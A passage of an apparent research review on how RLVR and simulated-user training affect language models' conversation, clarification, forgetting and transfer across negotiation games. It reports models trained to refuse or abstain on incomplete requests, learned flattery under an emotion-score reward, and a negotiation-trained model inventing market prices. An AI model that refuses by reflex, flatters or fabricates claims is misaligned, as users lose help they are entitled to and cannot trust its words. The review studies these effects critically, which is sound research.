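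Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *ICPO*, looked for this effect in two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They trained both with RLVR, using GRPO on mathematics for 600 steps. In the test conversations, a user begins with a vague version of a school mathematics problem and supplies the missing conditions over several turns. After training, the models were more likely to attempt an answer straight away and less likely to ask for the missing conditions. Early attempts were also associated with wrong final answers, possibly because a model that has guessed once builds on its guess.

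However, the models' final answers became more accurate, not less:

| Model | Before training (%) | After RLVR (%) | After ICPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.0 | 26.1 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.4 | 47.2 | 55.4 |

Wang and colleagues describe RLVR as impairing multi-turn conversation, and attribute the higher accuracy to better mathematics. That explanation is plausible, so RLVR could have worsened the habit of guessing while improving overall accuracy. A user who only wants the right answer would still prefer the model trained with RLVR. Guessing could do more harm where better mathematics doesn't help, such as when a user asks for advice about a colleague, but the experiment did not include such requests.

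Their method, illocution-calibrated policy optimization (ICPO), changes how the model is rewarded when a request is incomplete. DeepSeek-V3 removes one or two conditions from some of the training problems, making them unsolvable, and then classifies the model's responses by type. On these incomplete problems, a response gets 1 point if it asks, discusses, hedges or refuses, and 0 if it attempts an answer. On complete problems, a correct answer gets 1 point as usual.

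Wang and colleagues report an improvement of about 75 percent over standard RLVR in these conversations, but that figure matches the average gain over the untrained models. The gains over standard RLVR are 26 percent for the smaller model and 17 percent for the larger one. Methods that only keep a model's outputs varied during training also helped. The best of them raised the 7B model to 51.6 percent, achieving a little over half of ICPO's gain over plain GRPO. ICPO also gives a flat refusal as much credit as a good question, so it trains a model to withhold answers more than to find out what the user wants.

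*Verifiable Accuracy and Abstention Rewards in Curriculum RL to Alleviate Lost-in-Conversation* (Li, 2025) presents a repair that uses rewards a program can compute. The method splits each problem into pieces and reveals one per turn. In most training conversations, the model receives all the pieces and earns 1 point for a correct final answer. In a tenth of them, the method withholds some pieces, and the model earns 1 point only if its last response contains the word "Abstain".

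A model rarely succeeds in long conversations at first, so the training follows a curriculum. It starts with whole problems and records the average reward, then moves to problems split into two pieces. Each time the average reward reaches 80 percent of the whole-problem level, the number of pieces goes up by one, up to five.

Li varied the share of unsolvable conversations for Qwen3-1.7B. In this table, "accuracy kept" is accuracy when the information arrives in pieces, as a percentage of accuracy when it all arrives in one message. The last column gives the percentage of unsolvable conversations in which the model noted that it could not solve the problem yet, according to GPT-4o:

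| Training | Accuracy kept | Recognised as unsolvable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8 | 23.0 |
| No unsolvable conversations | 64.3 | 17.4 |
| 10% unsolvable | 71.9 | 68.4 |
| 20% unsolvable | 70.8 | 69.5 |
| 30% unsolvable | 62.6 | 72.8 |
| 40% unsolvable | 47.1 | 80.3 |
| 50% unsolvable | 27.4 | 92.8 |

Rewarding accuracy alone made the model better at using information from several turns but less likely to recognise that something was missing. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' findings, although a drop of under 6 points in one small model is modest evidence. Adding a few unsolvable conversations to training more than reversed the drop and also improved accuracy, but with too many, the model learned to abstain from nearly everything.

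The improvement also carried over to new kinds of task. Li trained only on mathematics and programming but also tested on database queries and requests to carry out actions. For the larger Qwen3-8B, recognition of unsolvable conversations rose from 31.1 to 69.7 percent on database queries and from 34.7 to 69.7 percent on actions. A rule-based reward thus taught one small part of honest communication, admitting that one doesn't know enough, well enough to extend beyond the trained subjects. But information arrived piece by piece in both training and testing, and announcing that a problem is unsolvable is not the same as asking a helpful question.

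Comparing existing models doesn't settle whether RLVR makes models guess too early. In figures Li collected from earlier work, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3 kept 57.4 and 62.0 percent of their accuracy when information arrived in pieces. The conventional models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 kept 65.2 and 69.4 percent, as we would expect if RLVR did damage. But Phi-4 and OLMo2, which are also conventional models, kept only about 57 percent.

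### Forgetting what the reward never mentions

RLVR could also harm conversation without penalising it, because training on mathematics changes weights that the model also uses for conversation. Researchers call the loss of old abilities during new training catastrophic forgetting.

In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied forgetting in models that process images as well as text. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on rewards for mathematical reasoning, its performance on a perception task dropped by 7 percent. Several open reasoning models also did worse than the models they were trained from on tests such as reading text in images. The usual penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model offers limited protection, because the algorithm computes it on the mathematics problems and not on the tasks the model might forget.

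Their repair mixes general examples back into the training and adjusts how much each objective counts. An objective gets more weight while the model is still improving at it or its results fluctuate, and less once it has levelled off. The perception score then rose by 2 percent instead of falling. But the adjustment is often small. At the default setting, two objectives with priority scores of 1.7 and 1.0 get weights of 1.07 and 0.93. The general examples may therefore contribute more to the improvement than the changing weights. That would help developers, since mixing in other data is simple.

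*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, making dozens of versions for each subject. They used either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning, without the drift penalty. Versions trained with GRPO improved at the new task while their scores on six general tests stayed nearly the same. Versions that improved as much through supervised fine-tuning lost a substantial part of their earlier ability, especially when the new task was mathematics.

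A simpler experiment shows why. A small network had to label images of even digits with any even digit, and images of odd digits with any odd digit. Suppose the network already tends to answer 4 for even digits. Reinforcement learning strengthens the correct answers it already gives, so the network keeps answering 4. Fine-tuning on examples that label every even digit 2 makes the network switch to 2, even though 4 was also correct. The further the new answers were from the old ones, the more the network forgot about an unrelated task.

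Shenfeld and colleagues measured that distance with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities a model gives to its possible outputs before and after training. In the language models, it accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in forgetting. When the researchers trained the small network on the set of correct labels that required the least change, fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The protection therefore comes from changing the model as little as possible, which reinforcement learning tends to do even when the training doesn't explicitly require it.

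The two papers can be reconciled, because RLVR can cause less forgetting than fine-tuning and still cause some. Phan and colleagues studied models that handle images and reported that the decline became clear after about 100 steps of training on mathematics alone. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small text model and mainly compared two ways of teaching it the same task. Their paper is also a reason for caution about evidence from models that learned by imitating a reasoning model, because imitation may have caused some of the damage that people attribute to RLVR.

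Neither paper tested conversation. The general tests in *RL's Razor* cover areas such as factual knowledge, common sense, checkable constraints and programming, so a model could pass them all and still have become worse at conversation. A small KL divergence also wouldn't protect a habit that the reward directly discourages. A model that stops asking for clarification after RLVR still knows how to ask but has learned that asking earns no reward, so replaying general examples would help only if some of them reward asking questions.

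### When developers put their effort elsewhere

Some weaknesses in conversation need no explanation in terms of RLVR. Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *TurnWise*, compared how well models answer a request on its own and how well they answer it at the end of a conversation. They placed each request after as many as seven related ones and made sure that it still made sense by itself. GPT-4.1 then chose between a model's response in the conversation and the same model's response to the bare request. A model that did equally well in both would win 50 percent of the time with its response in the conversation:

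| Model | Win rate in conversation (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 53.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 40.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 38.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 34.0 |

Almost all of the models got worse in longer conversations, including Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, before RLVR was in wide use. The drop was smaller for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-4.1, a conventional model. RLVR may make the drop larger in some models, but it can't be the only cause.

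A simpler cause of poor conversation is that open training data consists mostly of single requests and responses. Graf and colleagues generated conversations by placing several related requests before an existing one, then added 10,000 of these to the fine-tuning of Olmo 3 7B. The model's win rate rose from 30.1 to 42.9 percent, but its knowledge and instruction-following got somewhat worse. Adding 20,000 conversations during preference tuning, a later stage in which the model learns to favour the better of two responses, raised the rate from 35.0 to 44.2 percent with almost none of that loss. Since so little data reduced the weakness so much, it seems to come more from a lack of conversational training than from harm done by verifiable rewards.

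In January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had got GPT-5.2's writing wrong. He said OpenAI had limited capacity and had put most of its effort into reasoning and coding.

Altman was talking about how OpenAI spent its effort, so his remark does not show that RLVR worsens prose, even though developers rely on RLVR most for reasoning and coding. If OpenAI had improved GPT-5.2's coding entirely through better fine-tuning data, the same shortage of time and people could have produced the same disappointing prose. Testing whether RLVR was at fault would require comparing the model's writing just before and just after that stage of training, and OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

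The *TurnWise* results also illustrate that writing well is different from conversing well. On AlpacaEval 2, which uses single requests, GPT-5.2 scored 83.5 percent and GPT-5 Chat scored 88.5 percent, which fits the complaints about GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2 lost less of its quality than GPT-5 Chat did in longer conversations. GPT-4.1 judged both tests, and it may rate prose differently from the people who complained.

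OpenAI has since given writing more attention, at least in its marketing. Wright (2026), in *Anthropic Could Be the Real Winner in OpenAI's Latest Model Release*, reports that the company promotes GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, as good at drafting documents that don't seem AI-generated. The early reviews were poor, but people may dislike a new model for many reasons besides its prose, so the reviews don't show whether the writing improved. Astra is also just one release, ten months and several models after Altman's admission.

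### The case for rewarding the conversation itself

Good conversation includes asking for clarification and answering well after several turns, but much of the rest depends on how the whole exchange develops. Sensible advice in the first minute can make an upset person stop confiding, and a judge that scores each response separately will miss this. Imitating good conversations also doesn't teach a model what would have happened if it had replied differently. Reinforcement learning with a simulated user who reacts to each reply can reward the model for the outcome of the whole conversation.

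*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues at Tencent, 2025) builds a reward of this kind for emotional support. DeepSeek-V3 plays a user with a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply from the model in training, the simulated user reasons about how the reply made it feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes its next message to match its new mood. The conversation lasts up to ten turns, and the model's reward is the final emotion score divided by 100.

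The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 such scenarios. Its average final score on held-out scenarios rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to GPT-4o's 79.9. The share of conversations with a final score below 10 fell from 76 to 9 percent. The model's mathematics score fell slightly, from 77.8 to 76.6, and its programming score rose from 26.7 to 28.0. The best result, 79.2, came from training with PPO and having the model write out its thoughts before each reply. Without writing out its thoughts, the model reached 61.7.

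After training, the small model almost matched GPT-4o in the kind of conversation it had practised, but the gain carried over only partly to casual chat. With simulated users, its casual chat score rose from 37.8 to 62.1, while GPT-4o scored 80.9.

### Is an emotion score verifiable?

Wang and colleagues call the emotion score verifiable because the simulated user derives it step by step from its personality, its goals and the conversation so far, and writes down its reasons. This makes the score easier to inspect than a bare number from a reward model. They also cite evidence that the score correlates with a psychological questionnaire about relationships and with ratings of how empathetic individual messages are.

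But being able to inspect a judgement doesn't make it verifiable. A program can check a sum without relying on any model's opinion. A simulated user has no feelings beyond the number that DeepSeek-V3 writes down, so nothing could show that number to be mistaken. Even if the simulator always gives the same conversation the same score, its scores could still be biased. The emotion score is better described as a carefully structured rating from a model judge.

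DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and evaluation, so some of the rise to 79.2 may come from learning what DeepSeek-V3 scores highly. Wang and colleagues showed that the trained model was not just writing longer replies to get higher scores. They also found that it offered much more praise as training went on, and that praise increasingly raised the score. This pattern could come from sincere praise, which can comfort people, or from learned flattery.

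The design of the simulator also made a large difference. Wang and colleagues built a more demanding simulated user, which revealed less about its feelings and accepted 33 percent of the model's approaches instead of 52 percent. A model trained with this user scored 66.4 on the ordinary test, compared with 79.2 for one trained with the easier user. It scored lower even when tested with demanding users, at 44.7 compared with 59.6. A weak model probably has too few successes with a demanding user to learn from.

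Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue*, developed this idea further at Alibaba. Their simulated users vary in how readily they open up, how strongly they express emotion and how much they trust the model, which gives 24 types. The training favours types with whom the model succeeds about half the time. It calculates the value of further practice from the success rate:

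practice value = 1 − 2 × |success rate − 0.5|

The method assigns a value of 1 to a type of user with whom the model succeeds half the time, and 0.2 to one with whom it succeeds 90 percent of the time. This suits GRPO, which needs a mix of successes and failures. The method also adds a bonus for types the model has rarely encountered.

Wei and colleagues compared the original Qwen3-8B, the same model trained with RLVER's method, and the same model trained with theirs, and had three people rate the conversations from 0 to 4 without knowing which model had produced them:

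| Model | Final emotion score | Conversations ending badly (%) | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.9 | 29.0 | 2.3 |
| RLVER's method | 72.0 | 15.3 | 3.0 |
| Wei and colleagues' method | 79.2 | 11.3 | 3.5 |

The human ratings are the best evidence for this kind of training, because the raters had no part in producing the reward. They agreed with the simulator about which model was best. RLVER's method also improved results on a separate test of emotional intelligence that used a different model as the simulated user. The models had evidently learned something more general than the preferences of DeepSeek-V3.

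In one of the published conversations, the simulated user is a young illustrator whose partner has dismissed her work as a hobby. The model trained with RLVER's method joined in her hostility towards him and told her that he had ignored her by choice. Her emotion score fell from 40 to 10. The model trained by Wei and colleagues recognised that she wanted her work to be taken seriously, and the score rose to 98. The reward worked as intended here, since escalating the conflict lowered the score. But a different user might feel better after hearing that her partner was worthless. The score measures only the user's mood and ignores the partner's interests, so a model could get the maximum score by comforting the user in ways that are unfair to other people.

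### From simulated users to real people

Wei and colleagues' raters read conversations between the models and simulated users. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) had 283 people talk directly to the trained assistants, to find out how the choice of simulator affects the assistant that real people end up with.

The researchers trained copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and changed only the simulated user. For one copy, they used the most common method, which is to instruct a language model to play the user. For another, they first fine-tuned that same language model on messages real people had sent to chatbots. Two judge models, which could see the user's goal, scored each training conversation, so the reward was not verifiable. The problem of the simulated user would be the same with any reward.

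Participants worked on a blog post, a story or a personal statement for at least five turns. They saw responses from two assistants side by side and chose the one they preferred at each turn. A win rate of 50 percent means no preference:

| Comparison | Win rate (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing simulator against no training | 50.6 | 46.5–54.9 |
| Human-data simulator against no training | 58.1 | 54.3–61.8 |
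| Human-data simulator against role-playing simulator | 57.3 | 53.4–61.1 |

Training with the role-playing simulator brought no detectable benefit to real people, although it greatly improved the assistant's scores in simulated conversations. When the assistant talked to the simulator it had trained with, its score from the judges rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With the human-data simulator, which it had not trained with, its score rose from 60.9 to 72.9. The gain was smaller when the assistant's partner was less like the one from training.

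Suh and colleagues suggest that models playing the role of users are too cooperative and predictable. Real users rephrase things confusingly, leave things out and lose patience. An assistant trained only with polite, well-organised users gets little practice with this. It fell further behind as conversations with the more realistic simulator went on. Participants often found its writing stiff and heavy on bullet points.

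Making the role-playing more realistic helped somewhat. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the basic role-playing simulator beat the untrained one 55.4 percent of the time. This rose to 61.3 percent when conversations began with a real user's message and the simulator was told to behave in a particular way, such as impatiently. The assistant trained with the human-data simulator won 68.4 percent of the time. Using a larger language model to play the user made no clear difference, but a larger one fine-tuned on human messages raised the win rate to 75.0 percent, so a more capable model apparently makes a more realistic user only if it has learned from real users.

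The advantage of realistic users was largest in creative writing, role-playing and editing. There was no significant difference in mathematics and programming. We would expect this if the user's behaviour matters most in open-ended settings and least where answers are right or wrong, which is where RLVR works best.

RLVER's simulated user is also a language model playing a role, and its evaluation included no real users. Its gain of 66 points could mean a large improvement for people who need support, or it could shrink to almost nothing with real users, as the gain from role-playing users did in Suh and colleagues' study. RLVER may turn out differently because comforting someone is a different task from drafting a blog post, and because its simulated user has a detailed personality and hidden intentions, which may make it more realistic than the basic simulator Suh and colleagues used.

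## How far transfer depends on similarity between training and use

Many gains from training shrink as the test becomes less like the training task, including those that Suh and colleagues measured with simulated users. If we knew how fast they shrink, we could estimate how much of what a model learns in scored games would carry over to ordinary conversation. Researchers have mostly studied this with mathematics, puzzles and bargaining, so the evidence concerns skills more than dispositions.

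### The same task with one thing changed

The claim that reinforcement learning generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning rests partly on an experiment by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that handles text and images, on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to write an equation that combined the values of four cards to make 24. In a navigation task, it had to follow written directions through city streets.

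They then changed one thing about each task. Jacks, queens and kings had all counted as 10 in training but counted as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In navigation, the model had learned to answer with compass directions such as "north" and now had to use "left" and "right". Other tests changed only the pictures, from black cards to red ones or from New York to other cities. These are the success rates in percent on the changed tasks, except that the rows for new direction words count single steps:

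| Change | Before | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| New card values, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| New direction words, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| New direction words, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Red cards | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| New cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

In every test, reinforcement learning improved performance and fine-tuning reduced it. But the fine-tuned model's score of 1.3 percent is worse than choosing directions at random, so it probably kept answering with compass words. It may have been able to find the route but failed to follow the new instructions.

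The gains also depended on help that a model would not get in a conversation. In the card game, a program checked each answer, and the model could see the result and try again. Training raised the score with the new card values by 6.0 points when the model was allowed up to ten checks, but by only 0.5 points when it was allowed one.

Reinforcement learning also needed a suitable starting point. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial fine-tuning, every run on the card game failed because the model rambled. When they started from a model fine-tuned for too long, reinforcement learning could not restore its performance under the new rule. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes narrowing the gap between the two methods by filtering the fine-tuning examples, so part of the gap may come from the data rather than the method.

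### From mathematics to other subjects

A changed rule is a small step away from the training task. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested a much larger one. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways: with GRPO and a reward for correct answers, and by fine-tuning it on solutions from a larger model. They then tested it on other reasoning tasks, such as science and programming, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following simple instructions. These are the average scores:

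| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| RLVR | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

The paper gives RLVR's average on other reasoning as 60.0, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0. The correction does not change the ranking.

To compare models, Huan and colleagues compute an index by dividing the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics and multiplying by 100. The RLVR model scores 29.3 on the tasks that need little reasoning, but most of that comes from one test, CoQA, which asks questions about a passage in the form of a conversation. Its CoQA score rose from 10.0 to 28.2, a relative gain of 182 percent, while the gains on the other three tests were 9, 1 and 14 percent. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5. Much of the CoQA gain may come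 from learning the expected answer format, since a 14-billion-parameter model that scores only 10 percent may not be answering in that format.

Huan and colleagues also list this index for 15 existing models. All nine fine-tuned models got worse at the tasks that need little reasoning, while all but one of the six models trained with reinforcement learning, DAPO-Qwen-32B, got better. However, all six started from base models, which have a lot to learn about answering requests, whereas seven of the nine fine-tuned models started from versions that could already do this. The experiment with Qwen3-14B is better evidence because both methods started from the same model.

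Results look worse when reinforcement learning starts from a model that can already follow instructions. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models with their starting models, most of which could already follow instructions. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the others. Commercial developers usually apply RLVR to models that have already had some fine-tuning, so this comparison is probably closer to their situation.

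Hu and colleagues also trained separate copies of a small model on mathematics, programming, and a mixture of other subjects, using 40,000 problems for each. Training on mathematics improved performance in programming, and vice versa. Neither helped with law, finance or medicine, where questions often involve ambiguous documents and conflicting evidence, although training on such subjects did help with mathematics and programming. The lack of transfer to law, finance and medicine makes it less likely that the usual RLVR tasks will improve conversation, which has even less structure than a legal question.

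### Learning to cooperate from Tic-Tac-Toe

None of these tests involves a partner, but in *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), copies of Qwen3-4B learned by playing against or with each other. Two of the training games, Tic-Tac-Toe and a simple form of poker, are competitive. The third, Mini Hanabi, is a small version of a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, give hints, and share the score. For each game, the researchers held out a harder, related game: Connect Four, a more complex poker game, and Simple Hanabi.

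They also placed the trained models in AutoGen, a system in which several agents work together, and gave them mathematics and science questions. The table shows scores in Simple Hanabi, where 100 is the best possible result, and the average percentage of correct answers in AutoGen:

| Training games | Simple Hanabi | AutoGen |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 36.8 | 82.2 |
| Mini Hanabi | 33.9 | 81.5 |
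| Tic-Tac-Toe | 29.8 | 80.2 |
| Poker | 29.4 | 81.5 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe and poker | 11.5 | 80.3 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude from the last row that models need cooperative games in training to learn cooperative skills. But the models trained only on Tic-Tac-Toe or only on poker did nearly as well in Simple Hanabi as the one trained on Mini Hanabi. It is hard to see why training on both competitive games would help so much less than training on either one alone. The results may vary a lot between training runs, in which case none of these gaps is good evidence about the choice of games.

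The AutoGen results don't clearly favour cooperative training either, because the poker model did as well as the Mini Hanabi model. The untrained model scored 79.1, and the best gain over that was 3 points. The largest gain on a single test, 10 points on a mathematics competition, was three more correct answers out of 30.

An analysis of failures in a debate system is more encouraging. After training on all three games, the agents less often ignored what another agent had told them or drifted from the task. This is a cooperative skill, and the agents used it in a setting very different from a card game. However, they all shared the goal of finding the correct answer, so they had no incentive to exploit each other.

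Transfer also depended on the training opponent. A model trained on one poker game against a fixed expert scored zero in every other game, including the other poker game, and may have stopped making legal moves.

### Six negotiations and one small model

The most detailed evidence on transfer between social tasks comes from Microsoft. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on each of six tasks and tested every copy on all six:

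- In Deal or No Deal, two agents divide books, hats and balls that they value differently.
- In CaSiNo, two campers divide food, water and firewood.
- In Craigslist, a buyer and a seller haggle over one item.
- In Job Interview, a worker and a recruiter settle five terms, including salary and workplace.
- In Calendar, an agent arranges a meeting for a user whose preferences conflict with the other side's.
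- In Marketplace, an agent buys something for a user who has a secret maximum price.

They call their method SocialRL. Every task ends with a reward between 0 and 1, computed from the outcome. In the two price tasks, the buyer's reward is:

buyer's reward = (highest price − agreed price) ÷ (highest price − lowest price)

The formula counts any result below 0 as 0 and any result above 1 as 1. In Craigslist, the highest price is the listing price and the lowest is the buyer's target. In Marketplace, they are the most the buyer will pay and the least the seller will accept. If an item is listed at $275 and the buyer's target is $209, a deal at $242 gives the buyer a reward of (275 − 242) ÷ (275 − 209) = 0.5. In one game with these prices, the untrained model opened at $209 and paid $275, for a reward of 0. The trained model opened at $150, refused $250 and settled on $190, for a reward of 1.

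Within this price range, the buyer's and seller's rewards add up to 1. Their only common interest is reaching a deal, so training on these two tasks teaches a model to get a good price for its user rather than to seek mutual benefit. The other tasks leave more room for agreements that suit both sides, but they too reward a model only for its own side's result.

The next table shows how much each kind of training changed the score on each task. The last column averages the changes on the five tasks that the model had not trained on:

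| Trained on | Deal or No Deal | CaSiNo | Craigslist | Job Interview | Calendar | Marketplace | Average of other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained score | 0.583 | 0.476 | 0.318 | 0.479 | 0.301 | 0.174 | |
| Deal or No Deal | +0.073 | +0.015 | −0.036 | +0.002 | +0.069 | −0.024 | +0.005 |
| CaSiNo | +0.014 | +0.027 | −0.009 | −0.016 | +0.030 | −0.006 | +0.003 |
| Craigslist | −0.019 | +0.018 | +0.265 | −0.032 | −0.035 | +0.317 | +0.050 |
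| Job Interview | +0.027 | +0.035 | +0.010 | +0.115 | +0.072 | −0.013 | +0.026 |
| Calendar | +0.024 | −0.002 | −0.151 | −0.168 | +0.239 | −0.002 | −0.060 |
| Marketplace | −0.025 | −0.012 | +0.184 | −0.108 | −0.033 | +0.664 | +0.001 |

Training on Craigslist raised the Marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491, by far the largest transfer in the table. That gain accounts for all of Craigslist's average improvement, so its top average in the last column doesn't show that it is the best task to train on for general negotiating ability. Without Marketplace, the average change is −0.017, because the model got worse at three of the remaining four tasks. Calendar's average of −0.060 is also misleading, because training on Calendar badly damaged Craigslist and Job Interview but barely affected CaSiNo and Marketplace, and slightly improved Deal or No Deal. The average for training on Marketplace is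 close to zero only because a large gain on Craigslist cancels losses on the other four tasks.

The 28 transfers other than the two between Craigslist and Marketplace average −0.013. A model trained on one negotiation therefore typically got no better at another, unless both were about a price.

### How much of the transfer came from rewards?

Craigslist and Marketplace differ from the other tasks in another way. Hua and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples before using PPO, because the untrained model almost never made the low opening offers that work well in Craigslist. They also report scores for a model with only the Craigslist fine-tuning, which they used as the starting point for later experiments. If the Craigslist specialist started from the same model, we can separate the two stages:

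| Task | Untrained | After fine-tuning | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist | 0.318 | 0.397 | 0.583 |
| Marketplace | 0.174 | 0.444 | 0.491 |
| Calendar | 0.301 | 0.375 | 0.266 |
| CaSiNo | 0.476 | 0.502 | 0.494 |
| Deal or No Deal | 0.583 | 0.586 | 0.564 |
| Job Interview | 0.479 | 0.456 | 0.447 |

Fine-tuning produced 0.270 of the 0.317 gain on Marketplace, and PPO added only 0.047. PPO accounted for most of the improvement on Craigslist itself, but it lowered scores on all four other tasks outside training, and its average effect across the five was −0.020. The most impressive transfer in the study therefore seems to come mainly from imitation, which we would not expect from Chu and colleagues' results. Fine-tuning may transfer well when the examples show a useful move that the model would hardly ever have tried by itself.

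### Why the order of training mattered

A developer wants one model that can handle all six tasks. The researchers started from the Craigslist fine-tuning and trained a model with PPO on one task after another. They used the transfer table to choose an order that should work well and compared it with a random order and one designed to work badly:

| Order | Average score |
|---|---|
| Calendar, CaSiNo, Deal or No Deal, Craigslist, Marketplace, Job Interview | 0.627 |
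| Craigslist, Job Interview, Deal or No Deal, CaSiNo, Calendar, Marketplace | 0.585 |
| Job Interview, Marketplace, Craigslist, Deal or No Deal, CaSiNo, Calendar | 0.562 |

The paper gives the average score for the random order as 0.584 in the text and 0.578 in a table. The six individual scores average 0.585, so the figure in the text is almost certainly correct.

The order of training tasks matters because each stage can overwrite what the model learned before. Training on Calendar lowers performance on Craigslist and Job Interview, so the best order puts Calendar first, before the model has practised those two tasks with PPO. The worst order puts it last, when no later training can restore the lost performance. The model finished at 0.497 on Craigslist and 0.471 on Job Interview under the worst order, compared with 0.580 and 0.538 under the best.

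Later stages can also improve an earlier skill. Under the best order, the Calendar score rose from 0.621 after the Calendar stage to 0.733 after CaSiNo and 0.758 after Deal or No Deal. Both tasks helped, as expected from the transfer table. The final Calendar score was 0.742, compared with 0.540 for the model trained only on Calendar. Calendar accounts for about four fifths of the best order's advantage over the random order.

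This is promising, but Hua and colleagues tried only three of the 720 possible orders of the six tasks. They repeated the evaluations but apparently not the training, so we don't know how much the averages would vary between training runs with the same order. Each evaluation used only ten scenarios per task.

Training on several tasks at once avoids the problem of order. In another experiment, one model made its own attempts at five of the tasks and learned to match the word choices of each task's specialist. It reached an average of 0.597 after only 60 training steps, slightly below the best sequence and above the random one.

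### What makes two tasks similar

Hua and colleagues conclude that transfer follows the structure of the game, meaning roughly what the two sides bargain over and how many issues they settle. This fits the two price tasks well, but it fits Deal or No Deal and CaSiNo less well, even though both involve dividing a few kinds of items. Training on either one raised the score on the other by about 0.015, which is no more than the variation between evaluations, and training on Job Interview raised both scores more. CaSiNo is a weak test, since even training on CaSiNo itself raised its score by only 0.027. But if CaSiNo is set aside, the claim that structure drives transfer depends almost entirely on the two price tasks.

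Superficial similarity between tasks is a poor guide to transfer. Calendar and Marketplace come from the same benchmark and both involve acting for a user, yet training on one did not improve performance on the other. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found something similar outside negotiation when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one of four text environments and tested it on the others. The model did better at simulated laboratory work after training on a box-pushing puzzle than after training on household chores, even though the chores involve much the same kind of actions as the laboratory work.

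Liu and colleagues looked for properties of an environment that a developer could measure beforehand. Models transferred better from environments that gave them more information to read at each step and required harder planning. With only four environments, many other properties would fit the results equally well. But the researchers improved transfer by adding irrelevant details to the descriptions without changing the tasks. This is better evidence that the amount of information matters. None of their environments required an agent to understand another party's interests.

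Another way to measure similarity is to compare what the model writes. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) studies harnesses, the programs that manage a language model's work on long tasks. Transfer tended to be better when attempts at the new task shared more wording with successful attempts from training. One measure of this overlap is the share of three-token sequences in a test attempt that also appear in a training attempt.

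Shared wording would be a risky measure of similarity between social tasks. The prisoner's dilemma and Snowdrift, for example, can be worded almost identically but have different best replies to a defector. Conversely, training on the numerical public goods games in *Pedagogical Games* apparently improved behaviour in unrelated environments, so some transfer may not need shared wording.

The untrained model's mistakes may be a better guide. In Craigslist, it revealed its target price in 53 percent of its messages and opened almost exactly at that price. In Marketplace, it revealed its maximum price or budget in 62 percent of opening messages and immediately offered 96 percent of its maximum. Keeping the limit secret and opening lower would earn more in both tasks. Two tasks are similar in the way that matters here if the same change in behaviour improves the score in both. A developer could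 look for such changes by reading a model's attempts before training.

Similarity between training and use would not predict every effect. For example, after training on Calendar, the model became more likely to refuse a poor meeting time. The same tendency to refuse might have lost it deals in Craigslist and Job Interview, where its scores fell, but Hua and colleagues do not establish the cause.

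### Conversation has no fixed structure

Each of the six negotiations keeps the same aims and payoffs throughout, but a conversation can start as a request for information, turn into a disagreement and end with one person comforting the other. Its similarity to a training task can therefore change along the way. Different parts may resemble different tasks, and a habit that helps in one part can do harm in the next.

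Suppose a user asks a model how much to offer for a used car. The wording is close to the Craigslist game, but the user and the model are on the same side. If the model treated the user as it had learned to treat a seller, it would hide what it knew and insist on a firm position, and it might make things up. After fine-tuning on Craigslist, the share of the model's messages that mentioned market prices or comparable items rose from 4 to 30 percent. The game provided no such information, so some of these references were invented. Hua and colleagues treat this bluffing as a limitation, but they did not test whether it spreads to ordinary conversation.

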